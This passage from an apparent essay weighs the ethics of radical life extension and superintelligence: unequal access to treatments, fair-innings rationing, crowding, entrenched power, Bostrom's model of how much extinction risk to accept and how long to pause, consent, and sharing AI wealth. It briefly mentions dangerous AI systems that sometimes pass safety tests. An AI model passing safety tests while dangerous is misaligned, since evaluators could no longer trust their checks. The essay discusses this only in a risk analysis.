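In December 2013, the United States approved sofosbuvir, which cures most cases of hepatitis C in twelve weeks. Its maker, Gilead, charged $84,000 for a course there and about $900 in Egypt, and generic courses later cost as little as $60. Yet the WHO estimated that only 20% of people with hepatitis C had received a cure by the end of 2022. Most of the rest did not know they were infected. Egypt did far better because it screened about 50 million people in under a year and treated those who tested positive for free.

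The newest example is semaglutide, one of the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity. US regulators approved it for weight loss in 2021, when its list price was about $1,350 a month. In a November 2025 poll by KFF, an American health research group, 12% of US adults said they were taking a GLP-1 drug. In December 2025, the WHO projected that by 2030 these drugs would reach fewer than 10% of the people worldwide who could benefit.

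None of the three comes close to half within ten years, so Amodei's guess looks optimistic for treatments that patients take one by one. His guess covers all health benefits, though, and some spread more easily. He points out that releasing altered mosquitoes could end a disease through a few central actions, without treating millions of people individually. The infusion is more like the HIV drugs because people would need it for life, but it would have billions of patients instead of 40 million. One advantage over the hepatitis cure is that nobody would need a test to find out whether they need treatment.

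Amodei could also reply that powerful AI would make drugs cheaper and organize their delivery. No past case can test that claim, but hepatitis C shows that a low price isn't enough, and HIV shows how much depends on donors. Donmez (2026), in *WHO warns global health progress slowing amid widening inequalities*, reports that one person in four already faces financial hardship from health costs. The WHO figures behind that report stop at 2024, as Scientific American points out, so they don't include the effects of recent American cuts to foreign aid.

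### Withholding the treatment until everyone can have it

If the poor would have to wait decades for a life-extending treatment, perhaps the rich should wait too. The argument is that today's gaps between rich and poor are already unjust, and a society that licenses a treatment only some can afford shares responsibility for making them worse. On this view, it should not allow the treatment until it can offer it to everyone.

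The British philosopher John Harris gave the standard reply in a lecture, *Intimations of Immortality* (2002). He argues that if one of two twins had a curable cancer and the other an incurable one, nobody would leave the first untreated out of fairness to the second, since denying treatment to one would not save the other. Similarly, European hospitals transplant kidneys even though many poor countries perform few transplants or none. The American philosopher John K. Davis makes a similar case in *Collective suttee* (2004), whose title compares a ban on life extension to the custom of burning widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. He argues that taking something from people who have it is unjustified if those who lack it gain little or nothing.

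Harris adds that a ban would be hard to separate from a ban on ordinary medicine. Voters will probably have to decide whether to allow a treatment for heart disease, cancer or dementia that also lengthens life, rather than whether to make people immortal. Few would deny a patient a cure for cancer because it would also lengthen her life.

The reply is strong as long as treating one person leaves no one else worse off. That condition might fail if anti-aging clinics hired doctors away from public hospitals, or if long-lived people used their time to gain power over others. Writing for the World Economic Forum (2018), Davis himself says it would be far more unjust than today's inequality if the rich could live for extra decades or centuries and consolidate their advantages. Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, worries that citizens who expect very different lifespans would have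 fewer milestones in common, and that the rich might come to think of the poor as biologically set apart.

These are real harms, but a ban is an extreme way to prevent them when governments could tax the clinics or limit the power of the people they treat. A better argument for withholding treatment is that rich voters might fund universal access much sooner if they had to wait for it themselves. The history of HIV drugs is evidence against this, because rich patients bought them first and the price then fell by more than 99%. Harris relies on that pattern when he tells Live Science that short-term injustice may be the only route to greater justice. But the price fell because generic manufacturers competed and activists fought for access, and many people died in the meantime. Harris accepts that governments must make "strenuous and realistic efforts" to share the benefits, which is a demanding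 condition for allowing early sales.

### Haves, Have-nots and Will-nots

In his book *New Methuselahs* (2018), Davis divides people into three groups and asks what each can fairly claim. The Haves can afford life extension and take it. The Have-nots want it but cannot get it. The Will-nots could afford it but turn it down.

Davis thinks the Haves may buy any proven treatment immediately but should pay somewhat higher taxes to subsidize it for the Have-nots. In his review of Davis's book, the philosopher Nicholas Agar doubts that taxing "rejuvenated billionaires" would raise enough money if the first treatments are very expensive.

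Davis does not think that the Will-nots' refusal of life-extending treatment has to be immoral, but he compares it to disconnecting oneself from life support and calls it a kind of suicide. Agar rejects the comparison. He argues that aging makes death more likely each year without fixing a date for it, so declining treatment is closer to smoking or climbing Everest. A climber who accepts a high risk of death to reach the summit still hopes to come down alive. Agar thinks a person who values a recognizably human life can rationally accept a shorter one in the same way.

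Have-nots might also complain that the money should go to more urgent needs, such as bringing poor people up to a middle-class standard of living. Davis concedes that someone who controlled all of a society's resources might have to put those needs first. But he says nobody does, and people who control only a small share may still do good by funding life extension. Agar answers that people can criticize a government for spending too much on its army without having a complete budget of their own. In his view, a billionaire is free to fund life extension, just as he is free to buy a fleet of Porsches, but could have made morally better use of the money.

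### A fair innings

Public health services cannot pay for everything, so they need some way to rank patients. One is the "fair innings" principle, named after a turn at batting in cricket. It holds that everyone has an equal claim to reach a reasonable age, such as 70, and that any years beyond it are a bonus. Harris discussed it in *The Value of Life* (1985). Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, calls it the first sufficientarian approach to justice in health care and suggests that the age might now be 80 or 85.

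The British economist Alan Williams developed a graded version in 1997. He counted healthy years over a whole lifetime and gave a treatment more weight the further its recipient was likely to fall short of the norm. In his version, poorer social classes have a stronger claim to treatment because they can expect fewer healthy years.

Suppose the infusion made 500 years a normal life. If a fair innings stayed at 70, a healthy woman of 71 who had a heart attack would have no claim to treatment, even though dying would deprive her of more than four hundred years. That seems harsh, but it would protect people who never got the infusion, since anyone dying at 50 would have priority over every patient older than 100.

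If a fair innings rose to 500 years, Harris's version would give a man of 450 the same claim to the last hospital bed as a woman of 20. Williams's version handles this better because it would favor the woman, who has had 4% of a fair innings, over the man, who has had 90%. Savulescu's surveys suggest that the public would also favor her, since people strongly preferred to save the younger patient even when both would gain the same number of years.

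A 500-year standard would also mean that someone who dies at 85 has had only 17% of a fair life. This could be a powerful reason to subsidize the infusion, or equally a reason to distrust the standard, because 85 good years are no worse for the person who lived them when a stranger gets 500. Sufficientarians need to decide whether "enough" depends on what a person can do with a life or on what other people have.

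Enforcing an age limit would be difficult. Today a health service can stop offering expensive treatment and patients will die of old age, but patients who did not age would stay healthy. Harris considers a therapy built to switch aging back on after, say, 1,000 years, and compares it to slow poison. Ending a yearly infusion would be less like killing, since the patient would only start to age again, but she would still lose centuries that she wanted. Harris also doubts that a life has a natural end point. Nelson Mandela was 71 when he left prison, so by the 70-year standard he had already had his fair share of life.

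### Crowding

Gavrilov and Gavrilova's *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010) projected Sweden's population from 2005 on the assumption that nobody aged after 60. It rose by about a fifth in a hundred years, from 9.1 million to 11.0 million. In *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, Max More, who advocates life extension, adds that without it the population would have fallen by a third. Halting aging at 60 would therefore leave Sweden with about 80% more people than it would otherwise have.

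The result depends on three features of the projection. It assumes that Swedish women keep having children at the same rate and ages as in 2005, when they averaged about 1.8 each. It also assumes that people who stop aging at 60 still die at the rate of sixty-year-olds, which is several times the rate Bostrom assumes. Finally, it ends after a century.

The birth rate matters most. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, the couple explain that if women average fewer than two children, the population approaches a ceiling. To see why, suppose that nobody ever dies and that a generation of 100 people averages 1.5 children per woman. The next generation has 75 members, the one after that 56, and so on. If r is half the number of children per woman, all the later generations together add

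100 × r / (1 − r)

people, which comes to 300. At one child per woman they add only 100. At 1.8 they add 900, and at two or more there is no ceiling at all. A ceiling can therefore be very high, and a hundred years covers only the first three or four generations.

This may explain why Davis reaches a gloomier conclusion. In *Life Extension and Overpopulation* (2023), he and Shahin Davoudpour find that a life expectancy of 120 would add little to population at rich countries' birth rates, but that one of 1,000 years could cause severe overpopulation even at very low birth rates.

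Many countries will instead face population decline over the next few decades. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares how much lower death rates and higher birth rates could slow that decline by 2050. The UN currently projects that Belarus will have 8.4 million people that year. It would have 9.1 million if its women immediately began having enough children to replace the population, and 9.5 million if it had Japan's death rates. Lower death rates would also preserve more of the population than higher birth rates in at least 27 other countries and territories.

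*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* goes further and infers from the low birth rates of Korea, Italy and Japan that longer lives will probably reduce the burden of population. But those birth rates don't show what would happen if old people lived for centuries. Harris thinks birth rates probably fall because fewer infants die, which is a very different change from extending old people's lives.

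### Limits on having children

Orbiter's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension* presents one possible remedy if crowding became severe, a policy that Davis calls Forced Choice. People could extend their lives or have as many children as they wished, but not both. Harris lists similar options, including an "immortality tax", sterilization as a condition of treatment, and a limit of one child for people whose parents had them treated as embryos.

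Forced Choice is milder than China's former one-child policy, since anyone who turns down the infusion remains free to have as many children as they like. But the penalties would be frightening, because if a woman on the infusion had a forbidden child, the government would have to let her start to age or punish her in some other way. A tax would avoid that cruelty, but it would let the rich buy both long life and large families. People treated as embryos would be worst off, because they would live under a bargain they had never accepted.

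Davis prefers limits on births to a ban on treatment. In *Life-extension and the malthusian objection* (2005), he argues that even if only a minority chose the treatment, a ban would take so many years from them that their loss would probably exceed the total years lived by the majority who declined treatment. This assumes that only the total years lived matter, regardless of who lives them. If an island can support 100 people at a time, then over 1,000 years it could hold 1,250 people who live 80 years each or 100 people who live 1,000 years each. The total is 100,000 years either way, but in the second case 1,150 fewer people ever exist.

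On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, those 1,150 people have no complaint. The philosopher Peter Singer disagreed in a 1991 essay on aging research. He supposed that the second half of a doubled life would be good but less fresh than the first, and concluded that it would be better to have more people with shorter lives, even though nobody now alive would prefer it. Harris agrees that not creating people harms no one, but he still wants new generations for their new ideas.

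### Offices, property and power

When people die, their property passes to others and their jobs open up. A woman who invested $10 million at 3% a year above inflation and never withdrew any of it would have about $71 billion after 300 years. If the economy grew at 2% a year, her share of it would be nearly nineteen times larger than at the start. A yearly tax of 1% on her fortune would roughly cancel this advantage. Family trusts and foundations can already outlive their founders, so governments have reason to consider such a tax even if nobody lives past 100.

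Lifetime appointments would cause much bigger problems if people lived far longer. If the nine judges of the US Supreme Court never retired and had a life expectancy of 1,400 years, a seat would become vacant about once every 155 years. Fixed terms would solve this, and many countries already use them for their highest courts.

Dictators do not accept fixed terms, and for some of their subjects the main hope of change is that the ruler will grow old and die. But Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. A successor may still govern less harshly within the same regime, and a dictator who never aged would remove even that chance.

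People can have influence without holding office. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that after 452 eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more, and a disproportionate number of the outsiders' papers became highly cited. Apparently the eminent scientists had discouraged newcomers simply by their presence. Term limits would not stop a respected professor from dominating her subject for three centuries. However, she might also keep making discoveries, and funders could set money aside for newcomers.

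Harris considered sterilization and taxes in 2002, but concluded in *Immortal ethics* (2004) that the consequences of life extension were not daunting enough to justify regulation. That seems to take the political risks too lightly. If life expectancy were 1,400 years and the population were stable, about 2% of people would be under thirty, compared with about half of the world's population today. Reserved seats in parliament could give them a voice, but the older majority would have to approve those seats. Such rules would be easier to pass before the treatment arrives, because nobody would yet have centuries of power to lose.

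## How much risk may be imposed on everyone to end aging sooner?

Most people who promise a treatment for aging expect superintelligence to find it, but superintelligence might also kill everyone. Waiting would give researchers time to make it safer, but people who are already old or ill would die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the working paper that is the source of the 1,400-year figure, Bostrom calculates how long people alive today should want to wait.

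### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, to which some critics compare it. A patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. An operation is much more likely to kill him immediately, but if it works he gains many healthy years. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

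That answer depends on a person-affecting view, in which Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist. He therefore sets aside the fact that if everyone now alive dies of old age, their descendants carry on, whereas if superintelligence kills everyone, there are none.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, she has 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises her life expectancy when

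(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life. If m0 and m1 are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after, a launch is worthwhile when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

Making life twice as good raises the limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to 98.6%, because the extra years already account for most of the gain. If superintelligence added just 20 years, for a total of 60 remaining, the limit would be 33%. The 150-year lifespan that Amodei predicts would give a 30-year-old another 120 years, which works out to a limit of 67%.

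### Giving less weight to distant years

The 97% figure assumes that 1,400 years are exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. He therefore also considers the case where each extra year adds less value than the one before. The value of T years is then proportional to T^(1 − γ), and he uses a typical γ of 0.26 from health economics studies. With no discounting, the limit on acceptable risk becomes 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74, or about 93% (arithmetic).

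This curve may still overvalue long lives. It implies that a person should accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double her remaining years (calculated from the curve), and many people would refuse that too. The estimates also come from questions about ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence of how anyone would value a thousand extra years.

Discounting makes a bigger difference. If a person cares 3% less about each year than about the one before, the limit falls to about 44%. If self-concern fades by 2% a year, as in the earlier example, the limit is about 45%.

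| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 97% |
| 1,400 years, γ = 0.26 | 93% |
| 1,400 years, self-concern fades by 2% a year | 45% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 1,400 years, 5% discount rate | 32% |
| 60 years, all equally valuable | 33% |
| 60 years, γ = 0.26 | 26% |
| 60 years, 3% discount rate | 15% |

The limit in the fading row is based on fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years. If lifespans vary as they do in Bostrom's model, the limit is about 54%. Even the lowest figure in the table is far above any risk a government would knowingly accept from a new drug or a power station.

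### How long to wait

A launch need not happen now or never. Bostrom next supposes that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens. Without discounting, people should wait as long as the risk is above

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

where r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. The formula gives a threshold of 18.6%, so the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years (arithmetic).

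Launching early makes sense when safety progress is very fast, because the safety work is soon finished, and when it is very slow, because waiting is then hardly worthwhile unless the risk is very high. The longest waits make sense when progress is moderate.

The effect of discounting depends on how much better life would become. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years when life only gets longer, according to Bostrom's appendix tables. When life also becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

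When he combines doubled quality, a 3% discount rate and a γ of 0.26, the waits are mostly short. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, people should launch immediately if it starts at 5%, wait 1.1 years if it starts at 20%, and wait 8.4 years if it starts at 50%.

### The death rate in the model

These waiting times depend on how many people die during the delay, and that number is too high in Bostrom's model. He assumes a constant 2.5% (1 in 40) risk of death each year because that gives an average of 40 years left to live. This is about three times the actual rate, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.78% of 8 billion people. Over ten years, his rate works out to the deaths of 22% of the people now alive, compared with about 8% at today's rate. He explains that the 40 years is a rounded figure, but nowhere in the paper or its appendices does he compare the resulting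 rate with actual deaths.

The mismatch arises because real people's risk of death stays low for decades and then climbs, rather than staying constant. A population can therefore have 40 years left on average, with few deaths in the next ten. The 97% result still holds because it depends only on that average, but the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die in the next few years.

The table shows how long it is best to wait if the risk falls by a tenth each year. The last column uses the actual death rate in Bostrom's undiscounted formula.

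| Risk today | 1 in 40 die each year, no discounting | 1 in 40 die each year, 3% discount rate | 0.78% die each year, no discounting (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 24 years |

The last column is slightly too high, because people now alive would age as they waited and their death rate would rise. Even so, the wait lengthens from eight months to roughly a decade.

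The correction probably matters less in Bostrom's more elaborate model, where most of the safety progress comes early. He tests that model with the death rate falling to 1 in 1,400 a year once superintelligence is ready to launch, and at a 3% discount rate the best pause gets longer, but not dramatically. The actual death rate is between 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 40, so using it should lengthen the pause by less than that.

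### Fast development, then a short pause

The elaborate model separates the time before and after anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study that system and use it in the research. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as researchers solve the easier problems and harder ones remain.

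On these assumptions, Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Delay is most valuable at the end, so in many cases it is better to speed up the earlier phase and reach that point sooner. The best pause is often a few months or a few years.

He also models safety tests that a dangerous system sometimes passes. Under the best plan, developers don't fix a launch date but launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This helps only if they are willing to act on a failed test. The simulated tests can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

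The main weakness of this advice is that Bostrom assumes the burst of safety progress instead of deriving it from evidence. If the last stage before a launch were rushed, hurrying towards it would be a mistake. He says that the analysis supports no particular policy, because nobody fully controls the timing and an attempt to change it could have other effects.

### Priority for the worse off

Bostrom argues that prioritarians should want an earlier launch than the basic model implies, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it works. Many of them would die before the odds improved. By his reckoning, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations.

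Bostrom's conclusion depends partly on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are people with few years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. If they are people who have lived the fewest years, the young get extra weight, and they can wait longer. Bostrom rejects this second standard with an example. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but the only dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived fewer years.

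He thinks comparing whole lifespans is more plausible. In rich countries this comparison also favors speed, because today's children can expect longer lives than people now about 80. The "full cup" view, which he rejects, would favor a much longer wait.

A prioritarian could accept the example and still resist the conclusion. Bostrom ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence. But if a launch went wrong, a five-year-old would have one of the shortest lives, and a prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out would give that loss great weight.

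The argument also assumes that poor people would get the treatment in time, which the history of HIV drugs gives reason to doubt. A sick woman in Nigeria who died before the infusion reached her would share the risk of an early launch without gaining any extra years of life.

### Wealth is a weaker reason to gamble

In "The AI Dilemma" (2024), the American economist Charles Jones considered a similar gamble, but one taken mainly for wealth. In his simple model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. At the start, people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption.

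Society should stop running AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the annual growth rate is ten times the annual extinction risk. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should run AI for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra consumption loses value faster, at a rate economists often assume, society should stop after about four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total extinction risk of about 4%.

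On the steeper curve, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-time risk of death of at most one in seven (arithmetic), because extra consumption soon adds little to a rich person's well-being, while death would take all of it away.

As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should tolerate far more risk when AI also lowers death rates than when it only brings abundance. So the case for taking a large risk depends mostly on longer life. Abundance alone does little to support it, at least for people who already live comfortably.

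### A patient decides for himself

Nobody could opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone, the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. In the online discussion of the paper, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate and gives the patient's wishes no role. Bostrom replied that someone can analyze the options without settling who should choose, just as a doctor can advise a patient. He added that the real decision will probably not come from a fully legitimate process, so it is useful to know which way to try to influence it.

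That is a fair defense of the calculation, but advice about what would benefit people is not permission to do it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He grants that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Without it, he argues, giving people longer lives at a grave risk of killing them would be a kind of paternalism.

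Requiring unanimous consent would also rule out ordinary risks. Nobody could drive if every pedestrian had to agree first. Philosophers have therefore looked for weaker conditions for imposing risk.

Robert Nozick considered letting people impose risks on others if they compensate anyone they harm (*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, 1974). Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

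Sven Ove Hansson (2003) proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, since most people endangered by traffic also travel by road. Launching advanced AI would meet it only if the people put at risk could expect a fair share of the benefits.

Johann Frick (2015) defended judging a risk by each person's prospects in advance. A vaccination program that will kill a few children can be justifiable to every child if it improves each child's chances. By this standard, and on Bostrom's numbers, a launch could be justifiable even to a newborn. She might expect 73 years without it and, by simple arithmetic, would gain on average at any risk below about 95%. But the extra years don't justify the launch to someone who cannot get the treatment or would refuse it, as most of Pew's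 respondents said they would.

A delay also affects people who never agreed to it. A dying man of 85 might gladly accept a 20% risk from superintelligence, and a government that bans it takes away his only chance of survival. Harris made a similar point against withholding treatment from the rich. But launching superintelligence endangers people who would otherwise have lived, and most people think it is worse to kill than to fail to rescue. That is a strong reason for caution, though it becomes weaker as more people die waiting.

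Pollsters have not come close to asking people for the consent that Haggstrom wants. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The results suggest that a launch under present conditions would lack majority support in the United States, but the survey did not cover other countries. The question also did not mention the prospect of longer life. Haggstrom suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He may be right, but he cites no survey to support this.

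### Who loses when the average person gains

Bostrom's formula compares averages, so a launch can be acceptable under it even if many people end up worse off. Suppose half of humanity gets the infusion and half never does. The average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 720 years, and a risk of up to 94% is acceptable (calculated from the formula), although half the people gain no years.

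In a footnote, Bostrom adds that x could also stand for the share of people who die. The formula would then justify killing 96% of humanity so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would call monstrous. A shared gamble is fairer because nobody is singled out to die, but if it fails, nobody survives to have children or rebuild.

The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, since it gives every year of life a positive value. One reader of the paper worried that a few powerful people could use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a realistic danger, the acceptable risk of a bad launch is lower than the formula gives.

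Future generations are the largest group that the formula leaves out. Bostrom replies that he treats the person-affecting view as one voice in a "moral parliament", not as the whole truth. He adds that, in practice, governments care much more about their current citizens than about people who might live in the distant future. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

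Another reader tested how much a little concern for later generations would change the best time to launch. He assumed a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. In that case, existing people do best to wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for later generations' sake, they could wait 11 years. The risk at launch then works out to about 6%, compared with about 19% after eight months.

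Using the corrected death rate gives the same 11 years, even without any concern for future people. So the short wait in this example depends on both the person-affecting view and the high death rate.

Some readers also objected that the paper never estimates how likely people are to defeat aging without superintelligence. Bostrom does say that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years for a safer launch, at less risk than a ten-year wait carries now. In the discussion he says that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The current human trials support his view that progress has been slow. If he is right that such AI could help, that is a reason to use it on aging before taking the larger risk of launching superintelligence.

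### The 2026 calls to slow down

Haggstrom wrote his essay before Amodei asked developers to slow down. In it, he criticized both Amodei's January essay and Bostrom's paper, which he feared would encourage Amodei to press ahead.

The "extra year or two" that Amodei now wants would be worthwhile for existing people even if it added only a little safety. At today's death rate, about 62 million people would die during an extra year, while each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A one-year delay would therefore save more lives than it loses if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points (62 ÷ 80), and a two-year delay would need to lower it by more than about 1.6. This assumes that an earlier launch would have saved everyone who died in the meantime, so it probably overstates the number of deaths caused by waiting.

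Bostrom's model often supports a delay of that length. With doubled quality of life, a 3% discount rate and a γ of 0.26, his appendix tables give a best wait of 1.1 years if a 20% risk falls by 10% a year and 2.3 years if it falls by 50% a year. At a 5% risk, little or no delay is best.

Bostrom and Amodei may still disagree about when to slow down. Bostrom wants the pause to come once developers have a system ready to launch. He warns that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause again, push the work into military programs, or let computing power build up so that progress is more explosive when it resumes. He prefers that the leading company use up its lead on safety work, since the pause then ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is too short for Amodei's extra year. A longer pause would need rivals to stop together,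 perhaps with inspectors to check that their largest data centers were idle.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, an indefinite delay is best only when the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it. He also thinks a global ban might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. Those are reasonable worries about a ban, but they apply much less to a pause of one or two years with an agreed end date.

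## What would be a fair share of the wealth that AI creates?

If AI makes the world far richer, people will have to decide who gets the new wealth. Workers have shared in past growth because owners needed people to run their machines. If AI could do that work, most of the new income might go to the owners, and people who live on wages would need some other claim to a share.

### Why income could shift from workers to owners

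A country's income divides into a labor share, which people earn by working, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other productive property. In rich countries the capital share has historically been between 20 and 40%. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel use hammers to explain why it has stayed in that range. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns its owner less and each worker earns more. They think advanced robots would end this pattern, because the robots would stay useful with nobody to operate them.

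Economists measure how easily machines replace workers by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. When capital per worker grows n-fold and σ stays constant, the ratio of capital income to labor income changes by a factor of

n^((σ − 1)/σ).

Suppose the capital share of income starts at one third and capital per worker grows tenfold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 0.5, the capital share falls to about 5%. If σ is 2, it rises to about 61%. Most estimates from past data put σ below 1, but Trammell and Patel expect AI to push it above 1.

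Workers can earn more while their share shrinks. In the second case, wages rise by about 72% (arithmetic), while capital income grows more than fivefold. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh worked out when wages would fall. They ranked tasks by complexity and assumed that machines take over increasingly complex ones. If enough of the harder tasks always remain for people, wages can rise forever. If human ability has a limit and machines pass it, wages collapse. Wages may fall sooner if automation frees workers faster than investors build the capital to employ them.

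Capital is much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel estimate the American coefficient at 0.42 for incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the public stock that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. About half of poorer Americans' wealth is in their houses, which can't be used to build robots. Small investors also find it hard to buy into new AI companies, which often stay private for years.

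In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that the share of income going to owners of capital could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. Investors must earn enough to replace machines that wear out or become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3%, each new machine has to bring in more than 33% of its price a year, however many already exist. Once new machines bring in less than that, the stock of capital stops growing, and workers might keep 20 or 30% of income.

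The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to imagine both an AI that does everything and property laws that never change, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He adds that people found new work when they were no longer needed on farms.

Albrecht makes a good case against the most extreme forecast, but even a labor share of 25% would be less than half of today's, and most people have little income besides their wages. Thompson may be right about property law, but in that case people couldn't count on a promised dividend either.

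### Taxes and public funds

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash, and the fund would divide both among adult citizens. He valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both values would double in ten years. The taxes would then raise $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman's estimate was $13,500, because the taxes would lower the value of the taxed assets.

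Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to get a larger stake at once. A bill he introduced in June 2026 would make AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. Altman's tax would take about 27 years to halve the existing owners' stake (own calculation). Under Sanders's bill, a public commission would manage the shares and could use its votes to block company decisions. Sanders told an interviewer that Altman was "not enthusiastic", according to WHYY's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*.

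Fortune (2026) reports that Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% dividend from the companies to pay each American $1,000 a year. That estimate looks shaky because private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividend, bringing the total payout to $700 billion a year. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. If the AI companies couldn't pay that much, the fund would have to sell shares or send smaller checks.

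The tax would also apply to new companies when they reach the threshold, according to Newsday. A founder would lose half her company if it grew that large, which gives her a reason to keep it small or start it abroad.

Albrecht has a more general objection to yearly taxes on capital. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax and the tax takes half their return, firms must pay them 10%. Firms then use fewer machines, so each worker produces less and wages fall. Even if every country charged the same tax, owners could spend their money instead of investing it.

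Trammell and Patel concede that a capital tax would slow growth, but they still want a worldwide one with higher rates for the rich because they think almost nothing else would stop inequality from growing. Land taxes avoid the problem, since nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Albrecht's warning matters a lot while most people live on wages. If wages shrank to a few percent of income, the tax could do them little further harm, though slower growth would still leave less to share.

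### What companies offered in 2026

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, proposes a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses. The paper also suggests higher taxes on capital gains and on automated labor. Altman called it a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Unlike Sanders's bill, the proposal would not require companies to give up half their stock.

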